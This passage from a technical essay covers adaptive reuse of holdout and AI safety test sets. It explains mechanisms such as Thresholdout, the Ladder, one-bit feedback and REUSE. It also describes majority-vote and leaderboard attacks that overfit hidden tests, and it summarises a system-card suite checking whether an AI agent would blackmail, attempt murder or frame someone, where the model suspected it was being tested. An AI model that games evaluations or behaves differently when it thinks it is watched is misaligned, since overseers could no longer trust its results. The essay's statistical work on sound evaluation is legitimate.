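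Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version, which intervenes only when the training result looks too much better than the holdout result. This would suit a safety test, because engineers could study one set of prompts and use up budget only when the model fails noticeably more often on the hidden set.

In a simulation of the algorithm, an analyst built a classifier from random data. Each run had 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items. Every item had 10,000 random attributes and a label set by coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on fresh data. The analyst measured how each attribute correlated with the label on both sets, and kept those whose correlations had the same sign and were at least one standard deviation from zero on both. The analyst then combined the *k* attributes with the strongest training correlations into a classifier, using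 only the signs of those correlations.

With 500 attributes and an ordinary holdout, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, but did no better than chance on 10,000 fresh items. These results are averages over 100 runs, and the reported accuracy varied by less than half a point. About 5% of worthless attributes pass the screen by luck, which is about 500 out of 10,000, and adding up their small accidental correlations gives an expected score of 63%. The majority-vote attack works the same way, although here the analyst checked every attribute on held-out data and meant no harm.

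When the same analyst used Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy. A worthless attribute's correlations on the training and holdout sets typically differ by about 0.014, well below the threshold of 0.04, so the algorithm would return the training value for most attributes. The analyst therefore learned very little about the holdout from screening attributes. The training accuracy was still inflated, but the analyst could now use the holdout to detect this.

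An organizer could also prevent overfitting by never revealing anything useful, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which 20 attributes had a weak but real link to the label. A classifier built from exactly those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

The experiment used much less noise than the proof requires, and the proven guarantee is far too weak for a test of this size. For a margin of 10 points, 100 queries and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires about 1.4 million holdout items for each unit of budget. Rogers and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee for Thresholdout at the sizes they studied, even with improved bounds. But in their simulations, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 queries within 10 points of the truth whenever it had more than 5,000 items.

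They designed a method called *Guess and Check* to turn such good performance into a guarantee. It divides the data in two and lets any algorithm, including Thresholdout, use one half to guess an answer and a margin of error. It then checks the guess against the other half. If the guess passes, the analyst sees only the guess. If it fails, the analyst gets a rounded answer from the checking half, and later checks become stricter to compensate for the information this revealed. The guarantee holds for any analyst and any way of guessing, but the method stays useful only while most guesses pass.

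In the simulated workload used to test Guess and Check, most queries ignored earlier answers, but the query at every perfect square was harmful, for a total of 200 out of 40,000. Guess and Check beat the better of two simple baselines, data splitting and rounding the answers, when there were about 2,000 items or more. In one run with 30,000 items, only 4 of 40,000 checks failed, and the guaranteed margin was almost always within twice the actual error. Testing would be needed to show whether a series of safety fixes resembles this workload, since a developer who aims every fix at observed failures might trigger many more failed checks.

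### Many queries in few rounds

The number of queries overstates the danger when most queries don't depend on one another. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* distinguishes the number of queries from the number of *rounds of adaptivity*, the length of the longest chain in which each query depends on the answer to an earlier one. An analyst who measures 400 attributes and then asks one question based on all the results has made 401 queries in two rounds.

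This analyst can divide the data into two parts and use one for the 400 measurements and the other for the last question. The analyst fixes the queries for each part before seeing any answers from that part, so the number of items needed grows only logarithmically with the number of queries. For a 10-point margin and 95% confidence, this takes about 970 items in total. Giving each query its own part would take about 194,000. In general, *r* rounds need about *r*(log *k*)/α² items.

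Splitting by round requires the analyst to know where each round begins. Dwork and colleagues gave an efficient method that needs a similar number of items without this knowledge. Only rounds that cause overfitting add to the number of items it needs, so that number may be well below what the length of the chain suggests.

The program-analysis paper compares the methods on simulated data. In a two-round analysis with about 1,000 queries, the root-mean-square error was 0.050 with plain averages, 0.031 with Gaussian noise and 0.028 with splitting. In a chain of 1,000 dependent queries, it was 0.066 with plain averages, 0.036 with Gaussian noise and 0.050 with splitting. But in a program that searches for the best of several options, Gaussian noise raised the error from 2.05 to 3.41, while Thresholdout lowered it to 1.29.

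The paper's main contribution is a tool that reads an analyst's code before it runs and computes an upper limit on the number of rounds. In one 502-line program, it found 326 queries but a chain of only 12. The limit can be too high because the tool may count branches that never run in sequence. The tool then compares the square root of the number of queries with the number of rounds times the square root of its logarithm to recommend splitting, Thresholdout or Gaussian noise. The recommendation was the best choice in most of the test programs, though the rule ignores constant factors.

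Safety tests usually involve few rounds and many measurements. If one run reports failure rates for 30 kinds of harm, those are 30 queries but a single round, because the engineers settled on the model before the run. Splitting the holdout by round also lets engineers read every failed prompt in a part they have finished using, which no noise mechanism allows. For a developer who plans five fixes and wants detailed results after each, splitting is therefore much more attractive than it looks in the general comparison between *k* and √*k*.

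### Random subsamples in place of noise

Random subsampling can protect a holdout without added noise. Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that answers stay representative if each is computed from a few randomly chosen items and only a few answers are possible. If each of *k* queries reads *w* items and has *y* possible answers, a dataset of about *w*√(*ky*) items is enough, whereas using fresh items for every query would take *wk*. A given item seldom enters a small subsample, so replacing it seldom changes the result.

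To estimate a pass rate with this method, the organizer draws a test item at random, records whether the model passes, puts the item back and repeats. The analyst sees only the average of these results. Blanc shows that each draw adds at most 4/*n* to the *mutual information* between the answers and the dataset, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. If an organizer has 10,000 items and answers 100 queries with 100 draws each, the total is at most 4. A standard inequality then gives an average bias of at most 1.4 points for a query chosen using all those answers. Each answer also has ordinary sampling error, with a standard deviation of up to 5 points. A bound on average bias is weaker than the guarantees in the table above, but Blanc also proved a high-probability version that needs about √*k*/α² items, ignoring logarithms.

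Answering each query with only part of the test is easier to put into practice than adding noise from a carefully chosen distribution, and it saves computing time. It also works for answers that are categories, where it would be hard to say what adding noise means. A developer would still have to hide the individual votes from the engineers, since a vote attached to its prompt reveals a test item.

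### How the population changes the price

Knowing something about the population can make reuse much more efficient. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) assumes that the organizer can sample from a known distribution, and that no situation is more than 1/λ times as likely in the real population as in the known distribution. These assumptions hold with λ equal to one half when an experiment's inputs come from a known process and only the yes-or-no outcome for each input is unknown.

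The method answers from a running summary of the data and updates the summary only when its answer differs too much from the sample's answer. It makes at most on the order of 1/(λα²) updates, so later queries reveal little. It needs on the order of log(*k*/α)/(λα⁴) items and runs efficiently, which avoids the √*k* barrier for this class of populations. The high power of α is a serious drawback for small tests. With a 10-point margin and λ of one half, the formula gives about 140,000 items for 100 queries and about 320,000 for a million, before any constant factor.

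Adding noise allows less reuse when the items in a holdout depend on each other. In *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) studied datasets whose items can be correlated. They proved that, even if every query's average would be reliable on a fresh dataset, no method that simply adds independent noise to each average can handle more than about *n* adaptive queries, compared with about *n*² for independent items. Their hard case is a dataset with a limited number of distinct elements, each repeated many times. A safety test that rewords a few dozen scenarios into 1,000 prompts has a similar structure, so adding noise as if the prompts were independent would protect the test far less than the formulas predict.

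## How much does it help to reveal less after each round?

Besides adding noise, an organizer can protect a test by limiting its answers to a short list. If a developer learns only "pass" or "fail" from a run, that run can influence the next model in only two ways. This protection is easy to calculate and holds for any developer and any model, because the calculation counts only the answers the developer could have received.

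### Counting the possible messages

Suppose that everything the developer learns from the test is one of *M* possible messages, and that the organizer fixes the list of messages before the first run. A message can be a single "pass" or a whole series of answers. If everything else that shapes the model is also fixed, including the training data and any random choices, each message leads to one final model, so the developer can end up with at most *M* different models. The test items determine which of these models the developer gets, but they don't affect which models are possible.

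The margin for models fixed in advance, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, therefore applies, with *M* as the number of models and δ as the tolerated chance of error:

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list, including the developer's final model, has a test score within this margin of its true value.

The base-2 logarithm of *M* is the *description length*, the number of bits of test feedback that the final model can depend on. For a test with 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, ten pass-or-fail answers allow 1,024 possible messages, so the margin is 7.3 points. Ten exact pass rates carry about 100 bits, which increases the margin to 19 points.

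Dwork and colleagues gave the argument in a more general form. If a procedure goes wrong with probability at most β on fresh data, it goes wrong with probability at most 2^*b* · β when the analyst has already seen *b* bits of output from the same data. The procedure does not have to compute an average, so the organizer can answer any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether an algorithm picks roughly the same variables on the holdout as on the training set.

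Short answers and differential privacy protect a test in different ways, since a one-bit answer can depend entirely on a single test item, which privacy forbids, while a private answer can be any length. Dwork and colleagues cover both with *max-information*, the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise the probability of any particular dataset. Short outputs keep it small (apart from unlikely outputs), and so does differential privacy with δ = 0. The amounts from successive rounds add up, so an organizer can use noise in some rounds and short answers in others and still get a guarantee for the whole series.

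### When nearly every answer is the same

A hundred yes-or-no answers can form 2^100 different sequences, but far fewer if almost all the answers are "no". Nakkiran and Błasiok use this in *The Generic Holdout* to let scientists test many hypotheses on one dataset. The scientist explores one part of the data freely, and learns from the other part only whether each hypothesis passes.

Suppose the scientist stops at the first pass. Until then every answer has been "fail", so the scientist could in principle have written down the whole sequence of hypotheses in advance by pretending that each one had failed. Testing 100 hypotheses in this way therefore requires only the ordinary correction for 100 tests. If the scientist instead stops after *j* passes, at most *k*^*j* different hypotheses can come up in *k* tries. When each test wrongly passes a false hypothesis with probability at most *p*,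 the chance of any false discovery is at most

$$k^{\,j}\,p.$$

With 100 tries and a 5% limit on false discoveries, each test needs a *p* of 0.0005 if the scientist stops at the first pass, and 0.00000005 if the scientist stops at the third. For many standard tests, the number of items needed grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*, so the stricter threshold requires only about 2.2 times as many items. The same formula applies if failures are rare and the scientist stops after *j* of them.

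Nakkiran and Błasiok show that the guarantee no longer holds if the organizer also reveals how close each hypothesis came to passing, because the scientist can then combine failed hypotheses as in the majority-vote attack.

### The Ladder

A competition organizer mainly needs an accurate score for the best submission so far, and Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to provide only that. The organizer chooses a step size η and compares each submission's error rate on the test items with the lowest one reported so far. If the new error rate is lower by more than η, the Ladder rounds it to a multiple of η and reports it as the new record. Otherwise it repeats the old record, and the competitor learns only that the submission did not improve on it by more than η. Because the Ladder gives no estimate for these submissions, the limit of about *n*² adaptive queries does not apply to it.

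The guarantee again comes from counting messages. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, and each announcement lowers the record by about η or more, so there can be only about 1/η announcements. Anyone who knows when each one came and what it said can reconstruct everything the competitors learned. For *k* submissions this takes on the order of (1/η) log(*k*/η) bits, which puts the margin from the description-length bound at about

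$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\eta)}{\eta\,n}}.$$

The total error also includes the step size η, since the Ladder ignores improvements smaller than one step. A smaller step reduces this part of the error but allows more messages. The best choice of η gives a total error of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).

The number of submissions now hardly matters. With the constants from Blum and Hardt's proof, 4,000 items and 95% confidence, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 22 points for 1,000 submissions and 26 points for a million. But 22 points is still far too much for most purposes. Because the bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, halving it takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times as many for models fixed in advance.

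The Ladder did much better in experiments than these figures suggest. Blum and Hardt tested a version that needs no step size. It announces a new record whenever a submission beats the previous record by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. They attacked it with a majority vote of only the random submissions that had set records, since the others revealed nothing useful. On 4,000 labels, the final score stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of the random submissions. Each record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so *k* random submissions set only about log *k* records, which leaves the attacker few submissions to combine.

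Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real photo-rating contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The only changes in the top ten were a few swaps between teams ranked next to or close to each other, and the differences between those teams were not statistically significant. The contest had shown little overfitting, so this result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition. The evidence that it protects a leaderboard comes from the attack.

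A better attack can keep setting new records. Hardt considers a competitor who knows the right answers to some easy items. By getting these wrong at first and correcting a few at a time, the competitor can keep every random submission close enough to beat the record. Hardt proved that if a method's announcements stay close to the actual test score, its error can't shrink faster than *n*^(−1/3). This limit applies to the original Ladder.

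The *Shaky Ladder*, Hardt's randomized version of the Ladder, adds noise both to the comparison with the best score so far and to the announced score. With *n* test items, its error shrinks as *n*^(−0.4), so halving the error takes a little under six times as many items. In simulations of the majority-vote attack, noise about three times as large as the chance variation in a random filter's score removed most of the attacker's gain.

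For contests of ordinary length, the general method of Gribelyuk and colleagues has a better error bound than either Ladder. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it answers up to about *n* queries with an error of order 1/√*n*. An organizer could build a leaderboard directly from those answers. The Ladder is much simpler to run, but it protects less well when a test ranks models on many criteria instead of one.

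### One bit per submission

Bertran and colleagues removed the score from the Ladder. An AI research agent submits a model and learns only whether that model beat the best one so far. Any improvement counts, however small, so no minimum step size limits the number of improvements. The organizer instead sets limits in advance on both submissions and improvements, and stops when either is reached.

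With budgets of 50 submissions and 7 improvements, the possible histories are easy to count. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. By the time of the *j*-th improvement, the agent's history depends only on which of the other 49 submissions were improvements, and there are at most $\binom{49}{j-1}$ possibilities. Bertran and colleagues divide the 5% error allowance equally among the seven improvements. With 5,000 items, the description-length bound then gives these margins:

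| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 points |
| Third | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| Fifth | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| Seventh | about 14 million | 4.7 points |

If the agent had seen 50 exact scores instead, the same kind of count would give a margin of about 21 points. All seven margins hold at once, so when the intervals for an early and a late model don't overlap, the later model really is better. For accuracies well above 50%, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with an exact calculation narrows the intervals further. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, the last model scored about 94% and its interval shrank from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above.

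On all eight datasets, which included image classification and language modelling, agents that got one-bit (yes-or-no) feedback did as well on unseen data as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in one bit. It may be harder to guide safety fixes with one-bit feedback if each fix removes only a few rare failures.

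The budgets must be fixed before the run. Someone who watches an agent make seven improvements and then declares a budget of seven has chosen the bound to fit the result. The agent must also learn about the test items only from the bits, so the bound does not cover contamination.

### REUSE and the division of the error budget

The one-bit Ladder may return "improved" for a model that was only lucky on a few items. The margins limit how far the model's score can be from its true value, but they are often wider than the gap between one model and the next. REUSE, the method of Sun and colleagues, sets a stricter condition for systems that improve themselves over many rounds. In each round, a program proposes several modified versions of the current system, and REUSE promotes one only if it is convincingly better on a fixed test. The program learns which version was promoted, if any, but sees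 no scores from that test. With probability at least 95%, every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the population.

REUSE compares a candidate with the current system using only the items that one passes and the other fails. If the candidate is no better in the population, it wins each of these items with probability at most one half. The p-value is therefore the chance that a fair coin, flipped once for each of these items, would come up heads at least as often as the candidate won.

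The difficult part is deciding how small the p-value must be. Suppose there are *c* candidates per round, and the run has reached round *t* after *p* promotions. Those promotions could have happened in any *p* of the previous *t* − 1 rounds, and each could have gone to any of *c* candidates. This makes $\binom{t-1}{p}c^{\,p}$ possible histories, each leading to its own current system and its own *c* new candidates. REUSE allows each of these comparisons an error probability of

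$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\delta\,w_t\,v_p}{\binom{t-1}{p}\,c^{\,p+1}},\qquad w_t=\frac{1}{t(t+1)},\quad v_p=\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}.$$

The denominator is the number of comparisons that could arise at this point, so together these comparisons use δ*w*_*t*_*v*_*p*_ of the budget. The weights *w* sum to 1 over all rounds, and *v* sum to 1 over all numbers of promotions, so the total for the whole run cannot exceed δ.

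By default, half of each allowance goes to the promotion test and half to a lower limit on the size of the improvement. With eight candidates and δ = 0.05, a first-round candidate that differs from the current system on 100 items must win 67 of them. In round 200, after three promotions, such a candidate must win 91.

### The REUSE experiment

Sun and colleagues tried the method on a program that predicts forest cover type from map data. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds. The fixed test had 2,000 or 10,000 items, and they ran each method 30 times at each size. They called a promotion false if the new version did no better than the old one on 50,000 extra examples that no method could use. The table gives totals over the 30 runs and the average final improvement, in percentage points, on those extra examples.

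| Promotion rule | False promotions, 2,000 items | Final gain | False promotions, 10,000 items | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest test score wins | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| Same rule, but edit one of the four best versions so far | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 59 of 410 | 6.85 |
| Significance test at 5% | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| Significance test corrected for 1,600 comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
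| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

REUSE reduced the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7% to zero, with almost no loss of final performance. But the rule corrected for 1,600 comparisons also made no false promotions, even though its proposer saw the exact test scores, so the experiment does not show that this task required the allowance for possible histories. The false promotions also did little lasting damage. Always promoting the highest score gave the same final gain as REUSE to within a few hundredths of a point, although with 2,000 items the test overstated that gain by about 0.4 points.

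REUSE also used the test differently from the other methods. Its proposer first improved a draft on a separate development set of 20,000 examples, and submitted it to the test only when it looked clearly better there. In ten additional runs with 2,000 items, the proposer submitted a draft only about four times per run. When it has already used the development set to pick a single candidate, *c* equals 1, and REUSE counts only the rounds in which it uses the test. On the fourth use of the test, after three promotions, 70 wins out of 100 are enough.

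A variant that sent the best candidate to the test in every round made only 1.0 promotions per run with 2,000 items and 3.3 with 10,000, compared with 3.2 and 5.9 for the standard version. Much of REUSE's progress therefore came from the development set and from testing rarely. The hidden test still helped when the development set was poor. With only 500 development examples and a lower bar for submission, REUSE rejected all nine worthless candidates that reached the test, while the same procedure without the hidden test made six false promotions in ten runs.

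### What less feedback costs

The rising standard of proof means that small improvements late in a run go unrecognized. Sun and colleagues show that the smallest improvement REUSE can reliably detect is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}},$$

where *d* is the share of situations in which the candidate and the current system get different results. With 2,000 items, eight candidates per round and *d* at 10%, this is about 2.7 points in the first round. It rises to 6.3 points in round 200 after three promotions. With 10,000 items the figures are 1.2 and 2.8 points.

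REUSE can also prove much less improvement than it achieves. In the runs with 2,000 items, the proven gains added up to an average of 0.92 points, against an actual gain of 7.02. Comparing the final system directly with the first one raised the proven gain to 3.10 points, because this needs only one margin of error instead of one for every promotion.

Any rule that promotes candidates scoring above a threshold has to raise that threshold at a similar rate. To prove this, Sun and colleagues constructed a proposer that attaches a worthless change to each small but real improvement. It sets the size of the real improvement so that the candidate is promoted only if the worthless change happens to do well on the test items. After enough promotions, the proposer combines the worthless changes that did well into a single candidate with no real improvement. If the threshold has risen too slowly,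 this candidate is promoted too. This is a version of the majority-vote attack that uses only promotion decisions. The proof uses graded scores, so it does not establish the result for every pass-or-fail test.

For the people fixing a model, the greater drawback is that they learn almost nothing about what went wrong from a promotion decision. The chatbot engineers in the earlier example could repair 31 or 32 kinds of weakness because they had read the failed prompts. A bare "fail" would not have identified any of those weaknesses. Sun and colleagues' proposer avoided this problem by getting detailed feedback, including error rates for 14 subgroups of the data, from the development set. A safety team could likewise study a second set of prompts, as with Thresholdout, and receive only decisions from the hidden set.

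This arrangement requires more prompts, and it gives engineers little information about why a fix that works on the development set fails on the hidden one. The obvious next step, reading the hidden prompts that the model failed, would reveal far more than one bit, and an error budget based on promotion decisions would no longer cover later rounds.

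## How many rounds of fixing can a fixed safety test support?

Most bounds for reused tests apply to any score between 0 and 1, and their margins of several points are too wide for a test that a good model should pass with no failures. A clean run is much stronger evidence than an ordinary score, and one clean run of *n* fresh items limits the failure rate to about 3/*n*. Counting the possible feedback histories extends that limit to a test that the developer reruns after each fix. The calculation below combines these two standard parts. The combination does not come from a published source, but Sun and colleagues and Bertran and colleagues use the same kind of count to compare models by their scores.

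### The limit after several rounds

Suppose an organizer holds a test of *n* items, and a developer may submit a model up to *k* times, changing it after each answer. Before the organizer draws the items, one could in principle list every model the developer might submit. The list has one model for the first round and one for each sequence of answers the developer could receive before a later round. Let *N* be the number of models on the list.

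Now choose a failure rate *p**. Any model on the list that fails more often than this has a chance of at most $(1-p^*)^n$ of a clean run, which is less than $e^{-np^*}$. The chance that at least one such model would pass is at most *N* times as large. Setting $N e^{-np^*}$ equal to the tolerated chance of error δ gives

$$p^*=\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list that would pass cleanly has a failure rate of at most *p**. The developer's final model is on the list no matter how the developer used the answers, so the same limit applies to it if it passes cleanly. When *N* is 1, the formula reduces to the limit for a single run.

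With 1,000 items, each doubling of *N*, and therefore each bit of feedback, raises the limit by (ln 2)/1,000, or about 0.07 percentage points. The table applies the formula to 1,000 items with δ = 0.05.

| What the engineers learn after each round | Possible models, *N* | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | *k* | 0.30% | 0.53% | 0.76% |
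| Pass or fail, continuing after a pass | 2^*k* − 1 | 0.30% | 0.99% | 7.2% |
| Pass, or one of three bands for the number of failures | (3^*k* − 1)/2 | 0.30% | 1.3% | 11% |
| The exact number of failures | about 1,000^(*k* − 1) | 0.30% | 6.5% | no useful limit |
| The text of every failed item | too many to help | 0.30% | no useful limit after the first round | no useful limit |
| The text of every failed item, with a new part of the test for each round | *k* | 0.30% | 5.3% | no useful limit |

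In the first row, "pass" means no failures. Each round has only one possible model, as in Nakkiran and Błasiok's method when the scientist stops at the first pass. Going from one round to 100 adds less than half a percentage point to the limit. To keep the single-run limit of 0.30%, a developer would need about 1,770 items for 10 rounds and about 2,540 for 100.

The second row is for a developer who keeps changing the model after it has passed, for example to add features, and must pass the test again before each release. Each answer can now be a pass or a fail, so the number of possible models doubles every round. After ten rounds, the limit is still about 1%. For the same ten answers, the description-length bound gave a margin of 7.3 points.

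To give the engineers some idea of their progress, an organizer could report whether a failed run had 1 to 5 failures, 6 to 50, or more than 50. This raises the limit only a little over ten rounds. Reporting the exact number raises it much more, to 6.5%, because each failed run can then produce any of 1,000 different answers. That is higher than the 4% of items that the chatbot failed in its first run. (The exact version of the formula, $1-(\delta/N)^{1/n}$, gives 6.3%.) If the organizer gives exact numbers only up to 40 and otherwise reports "more than 40", the limit falls to 3.6%.

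When the engineers read the 40 failed prompts, the list of possible models has to include a filter for every set of 40 prompts that could have failed. The organizer can still get a limit on the failure rate by treating those 40 prompts as training data and only the other 960 items as the test. But about 10^72 different sets of 40 items could have failed out of 1,000, and allowing for all of them gives a limit above 17%. The first run had already shown that the original model failed less than 8.3% of the time, so a clean rerun gives no useful limit for the repaired model. The chatbot engineers who fixed every kind of weakness they saw and still had a failure rate of about 2.4% were in this position.

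The formula can also be rearranged to give the number of rounds a test supports. If the developer sees only pass or fail and stops at the first pass, a 1,000-item test supports one round for showing a failure rate below 0.3%, seven rounds for 0.5%, and about 1,100 rounds for 1%. If the developer sees exact failure counts, the same test supports two rounds for a 1% limit and seven for 5%.

### What the organizer must settle in advance

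As with the one-bit Ladder, the developer must set the number of rounds before the first run. If that number isn't known in advance, the organizer can give round *t* an error allowance of δ/(*t*(*t* + 1)), using the same weights as Sun and colleagues. With 1,000 items and testing that stops at the first pass, the limit is then 0.37% for a pass in the first round, 0.77% in the tenth and 1.2% in the hundredth.

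Every run counts as a round, even if the developer hasn't changed the model. Otherwise a developer could resubmit the same model until it had a lucky run. The formula covers these repeat runs if the organizer includes them in *k*.

Engineers may use any outside information that does not depend on the test items, such as user complaints or prompts written by another team, but they may not look at the items. If a member of the test team remarks that most failures were role-play prompts, the remark is feedback, and the organizer has to count all the other remarks that person might have made, which no one can do reliably for informal conversation.

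Requiring no failures is strict, because even a model that fails once in 1,000 situations would usually fail a test of 1,000 items. The organizer could instead agree in advance to pass a model with up to two failures. The same calculation, using the chance of at most two failures, gives a limit of 0.63% for one round and about 0.9% for ten. With ten rounds, accepting two failures raises the limit about as much as keeping the no-failure rule and allowing several hundred rounds, but it makes the developer less likely to spend months on a model that was already good enough.

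### Splitting the test

If each round of fixing uses a separate part of the test, the engineers can read every failed transcript in a part once they have used it. Suppose the organizer randomly divides 1,000 items into ten parts of 100. Any of the ten parts could be the one with no failures, so the upper limit on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, is (ln 10 + ln 20)/100, or about 5.3%.

That is slightly below the limit for ten rounds on the whole test with exact failure counts, even though the engineers learn far more. Splitting keeps this advantage up to about 50 rounds, at which point both limits are above 30%. A developer who wants more than a verdict from each round should therefore split the test rather than reuse it and report scores.

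Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation and the bootstrap, two common ways of resampling the same data, do not prevent this kind of overfitting. Testing on a random 100 of the 1,000 items each round would not count as splitting either, because the engineers would soon see items they had already studied.

Small parts are a weak test because they can show no failures by luck. In the example with 80 kinds of weakness, suppose the engineers fix every kind they see in each part. The failure rate falls from 4% to about 2.6% after nine parts, and there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one of the ten parts shows no failures. That result would be consistent with the 5.3% limit, but the developer might conclude that the work was finished.

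Splitting the test into two halves gives the developer a limit about five times lower than splitting it into ten equal parts. The organizer could give the engineers 500 items to run and read as often as they like, and keep the other 500 sealed, reporting only whether each run passed or failed. One clean run on the sealed half gives a limit of 0.6%, and ten rounds give 1.1%. In the example, repairs based on the open half would leave a failure rate of about 3.1%, and a model with that rate would have about a one in seven million chance of passing the sealed half. However, the engineers would see fewer kinds of weakness than they would with all 1,000 items.

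If a model passes everything in the open half but keeps failing the sealed half, the organizer can release all the sealed items and write new ones. It should not release only the failed items and keep testing on the rest as if nothing had changed.

### When the items are near-copies

All these figures assume that the 1,000 items are independent draws from the population. Test designers often start from a few dozen scenarios and reword each many times. A model that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others, so the reworded versions add less evidence than new scenarios would.

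Statisticians measure this with the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if results within a family of similar items are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if all the items in a family pass or fail together. For families of *m* items, Kaur uses the standard correction

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the *effective number of items*. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 25 versions each of 40 scenarios, and ρ is 0.1. The effective number is then 294, even though the correlation is low.

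The correction describes how much an average score varies between samples, and Kaur warns that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into an exact formula for rare failures gives only a rough answer. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from family to family. For the 40 families, this model gives a limit of 0.6% after one clean run, while putting $n_{\text{eff}} = 294$ into the exact formula gives 1.0%. Independent items would have given 0.3%.

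Both of those answers depend on ρ, and we can't estimate ρ from a clean run because all the results are the same. An earlier run with failures might give an estimate, but repairs can change ρ. For example, if engineers teach the model to recognize a scenario, it may pass every version of that scenario for the same reason.

A more cautious limit needs no estimate. If the designers drew the 40 families independently from the population, one item picked at random from each family gives 40 independent items. A model that passes all 1,000 items also passes these 40, so the formula holds with *n* equal to the number of families, however similar the items within each family are.

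| Design of the test | Limit after one clean run | Limit after 10 pass-or-fail rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent items | 0.30% | 0.53% |
| 40 families of 25 items, ρ = 0.1, beta-binomial model | 0.61% | 1.1% |
| 40 families, no assumption about ρ | 7.2% | 12% |
| 3 families, no assumption about ρ | 63% | 83% |

The gap between the second and third rows is large because we don't know how similar the items are. If a developer has a limited budget, writing new scenarios will usually lower the limit more than writing new versions of old ones. Organizers who split a test should also keep each family in a single part. Otherwise, engineers who read a failed transcript in one round will have seen a near-copy of an item in a later round.

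Repeated attempts at one item raise the same issue. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) worked out standard errors for language-model tests with related items. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, reports that when a test samples the same item repeatedly, these standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. One would expect a standard error three times as large from a test with one-ninth as many independent items.

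Kaur argues that an expert red-teamer who tries 100 attacks by hand, each based on the reply to the one before, has carried out only one independent trial. To get a second trial, the developer has to start again with another tester who knows nothing about the first attempt.

### A suite with three scenarios

The last row of the table corresponds to a real test. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes a suite of many similar versions of three core scenarios, built to test whether an AI agent would commit blackmail, attempt murder, or frame someone for financial crimes. The model behaved almost perfectly, apart from a handful of unclear cases in which it may have misunderstood the situation.

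If the three scenarios are treated as a random sample of extreme situations, even a perfect result would have given a limit of 63%. That assumption is generous, because Anthropic chose the scenarios deliberately and had used them on earlier models. The many versions show how the model behaves in those three scenarios when the details change, but they provide little evidence about a fourth scenario.

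Anthropic did not publish the full results, and wrote that it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of this kind. Its main reason was that the model often remarked that it might be in a test, but the small number of scenarios also contributed. Because the versions were so similar, Anthropic expected that the model recognized the test throughout, even where it did not say so. Anthropic still ran the suite because bad behaviour would have been worrying. Even one failure would prove that the model can fail, although success in three scenarios proves very little about how often it will.

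The same document contains a small example of fixing and retesting. Anthropic tested the model on 49 malicious requests to a coding assistant and 61 requests that were harmless or had both good and bad uses. With the existing safety instructions, the model refused 96.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 81.5% of the others. After Anthropic revised the instructions, these figures rose to 99.2% and 87.7%. The improvement may well be real. But even if the model had refused every malicious request in the second round, and the engineers had learned only "fail" from the first, 49 independent prompts would give an upper limit of about 7% on the true failure rate after two rounds.

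### Reuse budgets in software testing

Software companies commonly run automatic tests whenever a programmer submits a change, a practice called continuous integration. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does this for machine-learning models and limits how many models each test set can be used to test. The user specifies a condition, such as "the new model must be at least two points more accurate than the old one", the tolerated error, and the number of models to test. The system then calculates how many labelled examples the user must supply.

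The user also chooses one of three feedback settings. Under "full", the developer sees whether each model passed, and the calculation allows for 2^*k* possible histories. Under "none", the system accepts every change and emails the result to someone else. The developer cannot adapt to the result, so the calculation allows for only *k* models. Under "firstChange", the developer sees each failure, but the first pass ends the use of that test set. The calculation again allows for only *k* models, as in the first row of the earlier table, but the user may need a new test set much sooner than planned.

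Checking that each of 32 models reaches a required accuracy, with an error of at most one percentage point and a 0.01% chance of a mistake, takes about 63,000 labels under "none" or "firstChange" and 157,000 under "full". Allowing an error of five points reduces the number for "full" to about 6,300. Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable for many users, because two to four engineers can produce them in a day at two seconds per label. Few safety teams could write and grade realistic scenarios that quickly.

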